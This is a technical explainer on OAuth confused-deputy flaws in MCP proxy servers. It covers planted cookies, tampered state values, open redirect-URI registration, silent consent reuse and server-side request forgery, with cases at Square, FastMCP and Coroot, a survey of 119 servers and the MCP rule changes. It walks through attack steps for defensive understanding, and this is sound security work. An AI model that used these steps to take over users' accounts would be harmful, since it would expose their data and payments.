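The researchers assumed that an attacker could take over one Wix subdomain, sto.wix.com, and simulated this by changing a setting on their own test machine so that the name led to a server they controlled. They did not find a Wix subdomain open to takeover. The demonstration shows that the MCP server would have accepted a planted cookie. A real attacker would also have needed a weakness somewhere under wix.com, and large companies tend to have many subdomains to keep track of.

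The cookie already had the usual security settings. "HttpOnly" prevents scripts on a page from reading a cookie, and "Secure" keeps the browser from sending it over an unencrypted connection. "SameSite=Lax" withholds it from many requests that begin on other sites, but not when the browser follows an ordinary link or redirect, because the login has to return from the authorization server. These settings control who can read the cookie and when the browser sends it, but the attacker only needed to set it. Signing the cookie wouldn't have helped either, because the MCP server had really issued the planted cookie, so its signature would have been valid.

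The fix is to begin the cookie's name with "\_\_Host-". Browsers accept a cookie with this prefix only over an encrypted connection and only for the exact host that sets it. A server at sto.wix.com could still set a "\_\_Host-" cookie, but the browser would send it back only to sto.wix.com. The proxy must check for the full name, including the prefix, because an attacker can still plant a cookie without it.

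The prefix also matters for the secret in the consent form. A common design puts the same random value in the form and in a cookie, and accepts the form if the two match. An attacker who can plant the cookie knows the value and can submit an approval in the victim's browser. Cloudflare's earlier guide therefore uses the prefix for this cookie too.

As Obsidian says, the prefix reduces the ways an attacker can get in. But it offers little protection if the flaw is on the proxy's own host, where an injected header or script can set a "\_\_Host-" cookie just as the proxy does.

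### An unnamed server and Square

Obsidian Security describes two of its cases in detail. It withholds the name of the first company under the rules of that company's disclosure programme.

This MCP server had no consent page, and the company's authorization server treated it as a trusted client and didn't ask for consent either. Presumably this exposed any logged-in customer, including people who had never used the MCP server. The other attacks only work on someone who has already approved the proxy.

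The server gave the same client ID to every program that registered, and it used that ID upstream too. A per-client consent registry would not have helped, because approving one client would have approved them all. The server stored the client's redirect URI in the state value so that it would know where to send its authorization code, but anyone could decode the value and substitute another address. An attacker could therefore put their own address in a state value, include that value in a link to the company's authorization server, and wait for someone to click. The attacker didn't have to register a client or open the MCP server.

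Signing the state value would have stopped the substitution. But an attacker could still have registered a client and begun a login to get a signed value containing the attacker's address, so the server would also have needed to show a consent page and tie the state value to the browser.

The damage was greater because this server passed the upstream token straight to the client, which MCP forbids. The token contained the victim's username and access key. An attacker could use it to call the company's internal interface directly, rather than only through the MCP server's tools.

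The second case, Square, is closer to RepoBridge. Square processes payments for merchants, and its MCP server asked users to approve each client. But the server let clients register any redirect URI, used one static client ID upstream, and didn't check that the browser completing the login was the one that had approved the client. The researchers registered a test client, approved it themselves, and captured the URL that then sent them to Square's authorization server. When they opened that URL as a victim who had used Square's MCP server before, no consent page appeared and the authorization code went to their test site.

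One of the server's tools, "make_api_request", could send general requests to Square's interface. With the stolen access, the researchers could reach merchant profiles, transaction history and bank account details.

Obsidian's report duplicated an earlier one, so someone else had found the problem independently. Square responded by restricting the redirect URIs that clients could register, but the restriction applied only to new registrations. An attacker who had registered a client before the change could still use the bypass.

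Square could have closed this gap by rechecking the address at the start of each login. Deleting all the old registrations would also have worked, but every legitimate client would then have had to register again.

### The guidance of 25 November 2025

The revision of 25 November went beyond June's one-sentence rule and covered each of these attacks.

| Requirement | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|
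| Check the registry before the upstream login | A link opens the proxy's login page for a client the user never approved |
| Match the redirect URI exactly with the registered one | A link combines an approved client's ID with the attacker's address |
| Set the state value's cookie after approval and check it at the callback address | The attacker approves and the victim logs in |
| Use the "\_\_Host-" prefix | The attacker plants a cookie from another subdomain |
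| Put a secret in the consent form and forbid framing | Another site submits the form or disguises the page |

The guidance also requires a consent cookie to record the specific client ID, and not just that the user has consented.

The prefix rule applies to cookies that "track consent decisions". The guidance later refers to a "consent cookie or session containing the `state` value", which suggests that the rule also covers the cookie that goes with the state value. An attacker would plant that cookie, so the rule matters even to a developer who keeps the registry in a database and might conclude that it doesn't apply.

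The other is the rule on redirect URIs, which calls for exact string matching and mentions no exceptions. OAuth 2.1 lets the port vary for programs on the user's own machine. A proxy that followed the guidance literally would refuse a desktop client that returned on a different port, and the client would have to register again. Since MCP builds on OAuth 2.1, the exception presumably applies.

### Restricting addresses at registration

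Obsidian Security also recommends limiting which redirect URIs clients can register. It saw this defence on working MCP servers, but the guidance on confused deputies doesn't require it. The list of allowed URIs can include localhost, approved domains and the private address schemes of known desktop apps, such as the code editor Cursor.

This would have stopped both attacks that used c-77, even if Ana had clicked "allow" on RepoBridge's consent page. It would also prevent a proxy from forwarding people to a phishing site after they refuse. According to Blanco, the workflow tool n8n had such a flaw in April 2026. Pressing "deny" still sent the user to the attacker's address.

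The disadvantage is that someone has to maintain the list. Blanco cites complaints on Atlassian's developer forum, including one about Cursor, that Atlassian's server refused MCP clients whose addresses weren't on its list. In June 2026, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reported that organisations with exact-match lists couldn't log in from it because of the localhost address it uses. Anthropic closed the request in July as "not planned". An operator that wants to support many assistants will be under pressure to add addresses, and each addition makes the list a little less strict.

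Stream Vessel published a compromise solution on 4 November 2026. Anyone can still register a client with any redirect URI, but each user can trust up to ten redirect URIs for their own account, and the server checks that list once the user has logged in. A stranger can't receive a code for Ana's account unless Ana has added the stranger's redirect URI. An attacker could try to talk her into adding it, though that takes more than getting her to click a link. Because the list holds redirect URIs and not client IDs, Ana wouldn't have to approve Quill again if it registered under a new ID with the same redirect URI.

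## October 2025 to mid-2026: one library repaired three times, and a survey of 119 servers

Most developers use a library for a proxy's login code, so if the library's consent checks are incomplete, every server built with it has the same gap. The Python library FastMCP added an OAuth proxy in version 2.12.0. Between October 2025 and May 2026, its developers repaired the proxy's consent handling three times, each time because a different check was missing.

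| Fixed in | Date of fix or advisory | Missing check | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13.0 | October 2025 | whether the user had approved this client | anyone who had already approved the proxy upstream |
| 3.2.0 | March 2026 | whether the browser finishing the login was the one that gave approval | anyone who had already approved the proxy upstream |
| 3.3.0 | May 2026 | whether another website had started a login that reused an old approval | users of proxies that remembered approvals |

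### Version 2.13.0: approval for each client

The project published its advisory on 29 October 2025. CIRCL's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025), a copy of it kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a FastMCP server that logs people in through Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations. Like RepoBridge, the server uses one static client ID with the login service for all its clients.

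This was the same attack that worked on Ana. FastMCP sent the browser to Microsoft without asking the user to approve the client, and Microsoft didn't ask for consent again from people who had used the server before.

The vulnerable server in the advisory was the standard example from FastMCP's documentation, so a developer who followed the instructions exactly could still be open to the attack. The example's one tool returns the user's Microsoft ID, email address, name, job title and office location. An attacker would have gained little from that server, but people also build MCP servers that do more than return profile details.

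The MCP rule requiring consent for each client was four months old by then. Snyk's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy') Affecting fastmcp package* (2025) credits Den Delimarsky with the finding. It lists no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw, so an operator who followed only CVE announcements could easily have missed the flaw.

### Version 3.2.0: the check at the callback address

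By early 2026, FastMCP's proxy had its own consent prompt, but an attacker could bypass it by approving the client and having the victim log in. Obsidian Security had already found that the same method worked at Square and elsewhere.

GCVE's *FastMCP* (2026), a vulnerability database's copy of the 31 March advisory, explains that the proxy accepted any valid pair of state value and authorization code at its callback address, without checking whether the browser that sent them had approved anything. The researchers confirmed the attack only with GitHub. After reading the source code, they concluded that the attack would work with any login provider that skips its consent page for applications the user has approved before. They did not blame GitHub, since many providers legitimately skip the page.

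The advisory recommends the consent cookie described in the MCP guidance of 25 November 2025. According to the release notes from FastMCP (2026), version 2.14.0 of 11 December added several new features from that revision of the protocol, including background tasks. The callback check came in version 3.2.0, on 30 March 2026. Developers ask for new features and notice when one is missing, but a login without the callback check works normally for every honest user.

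The release notes for 3.2.0 lead with interactive interfaces and have one line on security, which mentions "CSRF fixes" but not the callback. Someone deciding whether to upgrade would have needed the advisory, published a day later. The advisory lists no fixed version for the 2.x series, and the notes for 2.14.7, which came out two weeks later, mention only a dependency problem, so the remedy for 2.x users was to move to version 3.

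The severity ratings aren't much help here. *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives 8.2 out of 10 (high) under version 4.0 of CVSS, the usual scoring system, and 6.1 (medium) under version 3. The higher score is based on the victim not having to do anything and the server losing no confidential information. Neither fits the advisory's description, in which the victim opens a link and the attacker may reach whatever is tied to the victim's account.

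FastMCP's proxy has had flaws unrelated to consent. OSV's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026), for example, describes tokens that the proxy did not tie to the MCP server the client had asked for.

### Version 3.3.0: old approvals and malicious servers

An operator can set FastMCP to remember approvals, which makes it behave like a proxy with a consent registry. *fastmcp is vulnerable to Confused Deputy* (19 May 2026), from the security scanning vendor Aikido, reports that in this mode another website could send a browser to the proxy's login page, and the proxy would reuse an old approval without showing anything.

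At first this looks harmless. If a website sends Ana's browser to RepoBridge in Quill's name, RepoBridge returns the code to Quill, which she has approved. But FastMCP describes how a malicious MCP server can take advantage of it. FastMCP calls the attack "AS-in-the-middle", where AS stands for authorization server. In Ana's case, it would work roughly like this:

1. Ana adds a second tool server to Quill, unaware that an attacker runs it. Quill opens her browser at the attacker's login page.
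2. The attacker's page forwards the browser to RepoBridge with a request that carries Quill's client ID, return address, state value and PKCE challenge.
3. RepoBridge finds Ana's earlier approval of Quill and skips its consent page. Codebarn skips its page too.
4. The code arrives at Quill, which had been waiting for an answer from the attacker's server. Quill sends the code there, along with the PKCE verifier.
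5. The attacker redeems the code at RepoBridge.

FastMCP's description covers the forwarding and the silent approval. The last two steps are a mix-up attack, the term in OAuth's security guidance for an attack in which a client sends one authorization server's code to another.

The registry entry was genuine, the redirect URI was correct, and Ana's own browser completed every step of the flow, so the callback check passed as well. The attacker still needed to know Quill's client ID, which is hard to learn when each installation registers for its own ID but easy when a program uses the same ID for everyone.

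FastMCP's *Changelog* (2026) confirms the repair, listing a change to "harden" silent consent against this attack among the security fixes in version 3.3.0, released on 15 May. Aikido names the same version and rates the problem high risk, while FastMCP describes the change as hardening rather than as a fix for a vulnerability. Aikido's label seems fairer for operators who had turned remembering on, since their users could lose access without seeing a prompt. Other operators were not exposed in this way.

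Aikido lists only versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.4 as affected and doesn't explain why the range starts there. The omission of earlier versions makes little practical difference, because the callback flaw affects all older versions.

The repair relies on the Sec-Fetch-Site header, in which the browser reports whether a request came from another site. FastMCP shows the consent page if the request did, or if the header is missing. FastMCP calls this a heuristic and warns that an attacker with a foothold on a related site could still reach the silent path. Its default setting, which asks for consent at every login, doesn't depend on the header.

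The header also means that remembered consent mainly benefits desktop programs. A web application normally sends the browser to the proxy from its own domain, which counts as another site, so its users see the prompt each time. A desktop program opens the browser from outside any website, so its logins can normally still pass without a prompt. Yet Denniss and Bradley want the server to ask again for installed apps like these.

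### Smaller repairs

Storing approvals in cookies also lengthens request headers, and many web servers reject requests whose headers are too long. Version 3.2.1 therefore capped the consent cookies and drops the least recently used approvals, which only causes an extra prompt.

In July 2026, FastMCP 3.4.3 began restricting dynamically registered clients to the redirect URIs they had registered. Cloudflare's library had lacked a similar check the year before. It is unclear from the release notes to what extent FastMCP had previously accepted other addresses. Version 3.3.0 had already tightened the comparison with an operator's list of allowed addresses, so that a path containing "/../" can't pass as part of an approved one.

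Some later fixes make the checks less likely to block legitimate users. The release notes from FastMCP (2026) include an August change that keeps earlier form secrets valid and a November change that lets consent cookies survive "concurrent approvals". Before the November change, approving one of two open logins could presumably break the other. These fixes probably help security too, because developers who get complaints about failed logins may be tempted to switch off the check that causes the failures.

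FastMCP built the consent page into the library, as pcarleton had proposed for the official Python SDK. As a result, a single mistake exposed every server that used the proxy, but one release could fix the mistake for all of them if operators upgraded. The FastMCP advisories include no estimate of how many servers were exposed or have since upgraded.

### How the survey found its servers

FastMCP is one library, and Obsidian Security's cases came from companies it chose to examine. The study by Zhou and colleagues, led from Fudan University, is the broadest attempt so far to measure how MCP servers handle logins.

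The team searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet, for text typical of MCP servers, such as the names of the protocol's messages. This returned 28,715 distinct combinations of network address and port. A script then sent each one the message an MCP client uses to open a connection, and 7,973 live servers replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

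| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40.55% figure counts servers that let anyone call their tools, but most of those that the team opened at random were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. The paper doesn't give the number opened. One was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake, where any visitor could read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. An open server like this isn't a confused deputy, because it gives everyone the same access and an attacker doesn't need to mislead it.

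### From 2,428 servers to 119

The researchers needed to register their own client automatically, so they kept the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration. Most of these dropped out as well:

- 387 were duplicates, such as several copies of one deployment.
- 32 turned out to require no login.
- 316 were behind a company's access restrictions.
- 207 failed to connect or to run.
- 50 advertised dynamic registration but didn't offer it.
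- 7 returned an answer at once, without any action by the user.

The remaining 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers. Excluding the seven that issued a code at once, without asking anyone, is slightly worrying. They may have been demonstrations, but from outside they look the same as servers with a missing consent page.

The team connected to each of the 119 servers through the AI assistant in the code editor VS Code and recorded the traffic. Its software matched each request to its response and separated the login between the client and the MCP server from any login further upstream. These are the same two logins shown in the two columns for RepoBridge. The software then looked for nine kinds of flaw.

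Some flaws, such as a predictable state value, were visible in the recorded traffic. To find others, the software sent altered requests, for example with a different redirect URI, and checked whether the server accepted them. The researchers tested consent pages by opening prepared links in a browser to see what appeared. They used their own accounts and stopped before touching anyone's data, so the study confirms that the conditions for an attack existed without demonstrating a complete takeover of each server.

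The software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 by hand. Most of the false alarms arose because the software stopped following redirects after five steps and missed later checks. The researchers reported only one missed flaw and calculated from this that the software found 99.69% of all flaws. That figure is probably too high, since the paper doesn't describe a full manual search of every server for flaws the software had missed.

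### What the 325 flaws mean

All 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw. The table gives the study's counts and what an attacker would still need.

| Flaw | Servers | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Registration accepts any redirect URI | 114 (95.8%) | a victim who approves the client, or a proxy that doesn't ask |
| Server allows logins without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 (68.1%) | a stolen authorization code |
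| Consent page doesn't show the redirect URI | 72 (60.5%) | a victim who takes the client for a real one |
| Login accepts an address that differs from the registered one | 28 (23.5%) | a victim who completes the login |
| Server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 (10.1%) | a victim who trusts the name shown |
| Proxy uses PKCE with the client but not upstream | 12 (10.1%) | a stolen upstream code |
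| Server accepts a state value with an altered return address | 7 (5.9%) | a victim who opens the link and completes the login |
| Authorization code works more than once | 6 (5.0%) | a stolen authorization code |
| State value is missing or predictable | 3 (2.5%) | a victim who opens a link |

The nine counts add up to 335, not 325, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to change the overall findings.

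The largest number, for servers that accept any redirect URI, needs the most caution. An attacker can register a client with such a server that sends codes to the attacker's website, but the attacker still has to get a code. In the paper's example, the victim first goes through the consent page. RepoBridge would still count as flawed if it had a perfect registry and a clear consent page but let clients register any redirect URI.

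The finding that every server had a flaw depends only partly on this item, because 102 of the 119 either didn't require proper PKCE or didn't show the redirect URI.

The combination of open registration and a consent page that hides the redirect URI is more serious. The paper doesn't count the servers that have both problems, but if 114 of 119 accept any redirect URI and 72 don't show it, at least 67 must do both. On those servers, an attacker's client that calls itself Quill would look like the real one even to someone who read the whole page, because the page omits the redirect URI, the one detail the attacker can't fake.

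The PKCE result matters less for this problem than its size suggests, because in the attacks on proxies the attacker has the verifier. In one of the paper's case studies, the server's mistake was to accept the attacker's address for the code. The paper presents missing PKCE as the step that let the attacker redeem that code, but the attacker wrote the login request and could have supplied their own challenge. Omitting PKCE still violates OAuth 2.1, and it matters when a code leaks from somebody else's login.

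The 28 servers that accepted a different address at login have the same error as Cloudflare's library. Fifteen accepted a completely different domain. The other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as a path that doesn't exist, which may or may not help an attacker.

### Proxies in the sample

Of the 119 servers, 81 logged in to another service on the user's behalf, as RepoBridge does. That design isn't a flaw, though the same number happens to appear in the PKCE row. At least 76 of these proxies must also have accepted any redirect URI, since only five of the 119 servers didn't.

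If the upstream service remembers consent, an attack's success depends on whether the proxy asks the user about each client and checks the answer at its callback address.

The survey doesn't show how many proxies were open to the attack on Ana, because none of the nine flaws it covers is a missing consent page for each client. The closest is the failure to show the redirect URI, which the paper labels "Consent Page Bypass". Some of the researchers' test links were taken from the middle of a login, like the address that an attacker copies after approving their own client. The 72 servers may therefore include some that skipped consent altogether, but the paper doesn't separate them from servers whose consent page omitted the redirect URI.

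The survey does count one attack on proxies directly. Forty of the 81 put information about the client's return address inside the state value they sent upstream, and 7 of those 40 accepted the value after the researchers had changed the address. The unnamed company in Obsidian Security's report made the same mistake. One of the seven could manage databases and change their structure, and a victim who completed the login would have given the attacker that access. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the return address on the server and sending only a random value through the browser, so that an attacker can't alter the address.

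### Can the results be generalised?

The rates apply only to servers that let strangers register clients. The study did not test servers whose companies added clients by hand or restricted access. Those companies may be more careful than the rest, but the study has no evidence on this.

The search engines also miss servers behind firewalls and content delivery networks, which handle traffic for many websites. Counting each network address and port once could merge separate servers that share a host.

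Zhou and colleagues blame how quickly the protocol changed. Within about a year, MCP went from no required login to a detailed set of OAuth rules, and many developers seem to have built only enough to make connections work. FastMCP's delay with the callback check fits that explanation. But older systems don't do much better. The paper cites Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, whose testing tool found that 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. MCP adds to the problem because many more small organisations run authorization servers and its design lets strangers register.

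### Coroot and the question of real attacks

The study led to nine CVE numbers, seven of them for registration that accepted any redirect URI. Another case followed in August 2026, in Coroot, a tool for monitoring software systems. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-79786* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team, anyone could register an MCP client without logging in and give any well-formed redirect URI. An attacker could then send a link to a signed-in user, receive the authorization code if the user approved, and take over the MCP session.

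The entry rates this flaw 7.1 out of 10. By that standard, nearly every server in the survey would deserve its own CVE, which isn't obviously right. Coroot's flaw is closer to consent phishing than to the silent attack on Ana, because the user still has to approve the attacker's client. The entry also doesn't mention an upstream service. The right score depends on how likely users are to refuse, and the research on consent pages gives little reason to expect that they will.

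Neither these FastMCP and Coroot records nor the survey reports an attack on real users. Snyk lists the October 2025 flaw as having a proof of concept, meaning someone has published a demonstration. Exploit Intel's *FastMCP* gives the callback flaw a score of 0.0004 on EPSS, a statistical model. The score is an estimated 0.04% chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because EPSS is a forecast, and models of this kind learn from detected attacks. Attacks on proxies are hard to detect, and victims would have little reason to report anything. The ConsentFix victims had to paste an address into a fake page, whereas an attack through a carelessly built proxy needs only a click.

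## November 2025 to July 2026: client IDs that are web addresses

The MCP revision of 25 November 2025 tightened the rules on consent and gave programs a new way to identify themselves. Under dynamic registration, Quill asks RepoBridge for a client ID and gets c-41, which identifies Quill only to RepoBridge. Under the new method, Quill's maker publishes a small file on the web, a Client ID Metadata Document, and every copy of Quill uses the file's address as its client ID.

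In July 2025, Paul Carleton and Aaron Parecki proposed using web addresses as client IDs, in SEP-991. Carleton had earlier proposed the consent page for the Python SDK under the username pcarleton. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) addresses the case where a user finds a tool server that the application's developer has never heard of, run by someone who has never heard of the application. The social network Bluesky already used such metadata documents.

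Dynamic registration had also become a nuisance to run. As Parecki (2026) explains in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, a server can't tell which client records are no longer in use. If it deletes one that a program still uses, the server shows an error page at the next login and doesn't report the reason to the program. Programs therefore tend to register again at every login, which creates more records and, at a proxy with a consent registry, another consent prompt each time.

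### How the server reads the file

Quill's file could be as short as this:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://quill.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Quill",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

MCP requires these three fields. The steps below follow MCP's rules and the draft standard they are based on, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026).

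1. Quill looks at RepoBridge's published settings to see whether it accepts such files. If it doesn't, Quill can fall back to dynamic registration.
2. Quill opens Ana's browser at RepoBridge and gives the file's address as its client ID.
3. RepoBridge fetches the file directly, without going through Ana's browser. If the address forwards to another one, RepoBridge must not follow.
4. RepoBridge compares the client ID inside the file, character by character, with the address it fetched. A copy of Quill's file on another website fails this check.
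5. RepoBridge checks that the redirect URI in the request is also in the file. For a loopback address, the port may differ.
6. RepoBridge shows its consent page with the name from the file, and should add the hostname, quill.example.
7. If Ana approves, the login continues as before.

If the file is missing or invalid, RepoBridge shows the error on its own page, as it does after a failed redirect check. RepoBridge still uses rb-1 at Codebarn, so nothing changes on Codebarn's side.

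### What control of a domain proves

The file shows that whoever wrote it could publish at that address. Dynamic registration proves nothing about who registered a client.

A trusted domain does not guarantee a trustworthy client, although Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) concludes that "if you trust the domain, you can trust the client". A hostile program on Ana's laptop can present Quill's genuine client ID and listen at the loopback address, just as it could copy an ID before. An attacker can also buy a similar-looking domain, such as Parecki's example acme-login.com, which could host a convincing file for an imitation of acme.com.

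The attacker's file can also give its program's name as Quill and link to Quill's real homepage. Servers aren't allowed to reject the file for this, because many honest companies keep their website and their client file in different places. Logos get more protection, because a server that displays one must fetch and show its own copy, which stops the file's owner from swapping the picture after someone has checked it.

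Carleton and Parecki argue that a server can trust that the client controls the redirect URIs in the file, but the file proves only that its owner chose them. The draft lets a server require the URIs to be on the same domain as the file but doesn't make this mandatory, partly for compatibility with an older system. That rule wouldn't stop an attacker who keeps both on one domain.

The domain can also mislead. If a website lets users upload files, a stranger may be able to publish a client file under the website's name. A site that copies part of a request into its response could also serve a file that an attacker wrote. Parecki and Smith forbid clients from building their files from outside input for this reason, but RepoBridge can't check that clients comply.

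FastMCP puts a "verified domain" badge on the consent page for these clients, arguing that users then know which organisation is requesting access. The attacker's client would also get a badge, for the attacker's domain, so Ana would have to notice that the domain is wrong.

### Domain trust policies

The server can do some of this checking for the user. Carleton and Parecki distinguish open servers, which accept any client file, from protected servers, which accept only certain domains or clients. Parecki and Smith suggest policies in between, such as showing an extra warning to the first 100 users who authorize a client, or to anyone approving a client whose domain is new. They also suggest relaxing the checks for domains the server knows.

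The draft doesn't discuss how an attacker could get past a user count by supplying the first hundred approvals from their own accounts. At a proxy without accounts, a hundred fresh browsers would probably be enough. The age of a domain is harder to fake, although attackers can buy old domains.

MCP leaves these policies optional. Parecki concedes that a server that accepts every address without one is roughly as exposed to impersonation as it would be under dynamic registration; the only thing it avoids is the record-keeping.

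Client IDs that are web addresses make it easier for organisations to set policies. An administrator can approve Quill's address before any employee has used the program, which was nearly impossible when a program had no ID until it first registered. Quill doesn't have to behave any differently, because it gives the same address everywhere.

### Keys and attestation

Anyone can read the file, so it can't contain a password that the client shares with the server, but it can contain a public key. An assistant that runs on its maker's web server keeps the matching private key there and signs a short statement when it redeems an authorization code. RepoBridge checks the signature against the key in the file. If the file lists this method and the server supports it, the server must require the signature.

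The maker can replace the key by editing the file, without contacting each server. But a signature proves only that the program belongs with the file, and an attacker can publish a file with their own key.

A key inside a desktop program is no safer than a password there. The proposed answer is to leave the key with the maker, in a service that vouches for each installation:

1. Quill contacts a server that its maker runs and shows that it is genuine. On a phone, the operating system can help with this. Elsewhere, Ana might log in to her Quill account.
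2. The maker's server returns a signed statement that expires soon.
3. Quill presents the statement to RepoBridge when it redeems its code.
4. RepoBridge checks it against the public key in Quill's file.

This procedure, called client attestation, makes impersonation harder but not impossible. Carleton and Parecki note that an attacker could still relay requests to the maker's signing server. If that server relies only on Ana's login, a hostile program could try to get her to log in there too. In an earlier post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers said the strongest protection would come from the operating system, which would confirm that software is what its maker released. They listed this as future work. According to Parecki, phones already have a similar check and desktop systems don't. Many MCP clients run on desktops.

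Desktop programs can use DPoP, an OAuth extension that ties a token to a key held by the program, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. DPoP doesn't prevent impersonation, though, because a hostile program that logs in under Quill's ID gets a token tied to its own key.

### Fetching addresses that strangers choose

A server that accepts these files will fetch a web address on request, including one supplied by an attacker. The address could point to an administration page on the server's internal network, which the server can reach but the attacker can't. In this attack, called server-side request forgery, the server is again a confused deputy, because it uses its own network access to reach a target that someone else chose.

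Parecki and Smith forbid servers to fetch from internal and other special-purpose addresses, and recommend that they read no more than 5 kilobytes. Checking the address before the fetch isn't enough, because an attacker's domain can resolve to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance therefore suggests using the same lookup result for the check and the fetch, or sending the requests through a separate proxy that blocks internal destinations.

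Carleton and Parecki also advise servers to fetch the file only after the user has logged in. A proxy like RepoBridge can't do this because it has no accounts of its own and needs the file for the consent page, which must come before the login at Codebarn. Anyone on the internet can therefore make RepoBridge fetch an address, so its filter has to be correct.

An attacker could also make many servers send requests to one victim to overload it. Carleton and Parecki consider this attack unattractive because the attacker must send about as much traffic as the victim receives. Each fetch also slightly reduces privacy, because it shows the file's owner that someone is trying to log in at RepoBridge, and when. A server that keeps a copy of the file reveals less.

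### What changes in the registry

RepoBridge can now record that Ana approved Quill's address instead of c-41. That removes a good part of the trouble with repeated prompts and brings some new trouble:

| Event | Client ID from dynamic registration | Client ID that is a web address |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reinstalls Quill | new ID, so RepoBridge asks again | same ID, so her approval still applies |
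| The operator wants to block a program | has to find every record for it | blocks one address or domain |
| Quill's maker changes the return address | Quill registers again under a new ID | the file changes, the ID doesn't |
| Quill's maker loses the domain | the record at RepoBridge stays as it was | the new owner takes over the ID |
| A hostile program wants to copy the ID | has to find it on Ana's laptop | can read it on the web |

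Ana sees fewer unexplained prompts, so she has more reason to suspect one that appears. Recording refusals also becomes more useful, because after RepoBridge records a refusal for an attacker's domain, the attacker has to get another domain.

Changes to the file are more worrying. Suppose the registry holds only a user and a client ID, which is all MCP's guidance requires. Someone who takes over quill.example, for instance after the domain expires, can add their own website to the file's list of redirect URIs. RepoBridge will then find a valid file and an existing approval for everyone who has ever approved Quill, so all of them could be exposed. Under dynamic registration, an outsider could not edit the record this way.

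MCP's guidance tells a proxy to reject a redirect URI that "has changed without re-registration". With a metadata file there is no registration to repeat, so it's unclear how the rule applies. Parecki and Smith leave the decision to the server, which may cancel old approvals or ask for new ones when important parts of the file change.

The simplest repair is to store the redirect URI with each approval, as in the more careful registry entry for c-41. RepoBridge would then ask Ana again when she hasn't approved the address, whatever the file contains. FastMCP does this when an operator lets it remember approvals. It also accepts wildcard patterns in clients' files, so one file can cover addresses that its author never listed. MCP's guidance and the draft both call for exact matching.

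Deciding what else should trigger a prompt is harder. A new key might mean that an attacker has taken over the file, or that the maker is replacing keys regularly, as it should. If RepoBridge prompted Ana after every change, she would again be approving prompts she doesn't understand.

Servers also keep copies of files to avoid fetching them at every login. Carleton and Parecki recommend keeping a copy for at most 24 hours. If Quill's maker removes an attacker's address from the file, RepoBridge may keep accepting that address until its copy expires.

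Parecki and Smith add one firm rule, that a remembered approval must apply only to the combination of client and resource. The resource is the MCP server the client wants to use. The rule makes no difference to RepoBridge, which runs a single server, but a company with ten tool servers behind one login can't treat a client's approval for the calendar server as approval for the payroll server.

### The attack on Ana without dynamic registration

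MCP's guidance still lists dynamic registration as one of the four conditions the proxy attack requires. Suppose the operator of RepoBridge, which has no consent page, reads this, switches off dynamic registration and accepts only metadata files.

1. The attacker publishes a file on their own website. It names the program Quill and lists a redirect URI on the same site.
2. The attacker sends Ana a login link to RepoBridge with the file's address as the client ID.
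3. Ana clicks. RepoBridge fetches the file and finds that the client ID and the redirect URI both match.
4. The login then runs as in the original attack, and RepoBridge sends a code of its own to the attacker's website.

The attack still works, because a metadata file also lets a stranger add a new return address without review. The attacker already needs a website to receive the code, so hosting the file there takes almost no extra work. These steps follow from the published flow, but neither Obsidian Security nor FastMCP reports anyone using them.

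| RepoBridge's defence | Attacker registers a client | Attacker hosts a file |
|---|---|---|
| None | silent success | silent success |
| Dynamic registration switched off | fails | silent success |
| Approved return addresses, checked only at registration | fails | silent success |
| Approved return addresses, checked at every login | fails | fails |
| Consent page for each client, with the other checks in place | Ana has to approve | Ana has to approve, and can see the file's domain |

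The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 authorization rules keep the June 2025 sentence about consent for each "dynamically registered client". The security guidance adds only that the attack "still applies" to proxies that support dynamic registration. From this wording, a developer could reasonably but wrongly infer that other proxies are safe.

Other parts of the same guidance do cover these clients. The registry has to include approved client IDs however the clients obtained them, and OAuth's general requirement of explicit consent has no exception for metadata files. FastMCP shows the same consent page for both kinds of client. But it accepts metadata files by default, so turning the consent page off leaves this route open even if nobody can register. The published conditions would be accurate if the second one referred to clients that the proxy accepts without review.

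Obsidian Security's advice to restrict redirect URIs during registration needs the same extension, because a client with a file never registers. When Square restricted its redirect URIs, the new rule did not cover clients that had registered earlier. A proxy that reads the file at each login avoids this gap, as long as it also checks the file's redirect URIs against its own list each time.

The problem would go away if Codebarn accepted metadata files directly. Quill would then log in at Codebarn under its own address, and Codebarn's consent page and its record of Ana's approval would both name Quill rather than RepoBridge. Obsidian Security expects more companies to build MCP servers into their own products for this reason. Codebarn would still have to worry about imitations, but it wouldn't have to store a record for every installation, which was one objection to dynamic registration.

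### The July 2026 revision and adoption so far

The Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated dynamic registration. According to the revision's list of changes, dynamic registration remains available for authorization servers that don't support metadata files, but new software shouldn't adopt it. Deprecated features stay for at least twelve months, so it could be removed in late July 2027 at the earliest.

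Under the Model Context Protocol's registration rules, a client that doesn't already have an ID from the server should now try a metadata file before dynamic registration.

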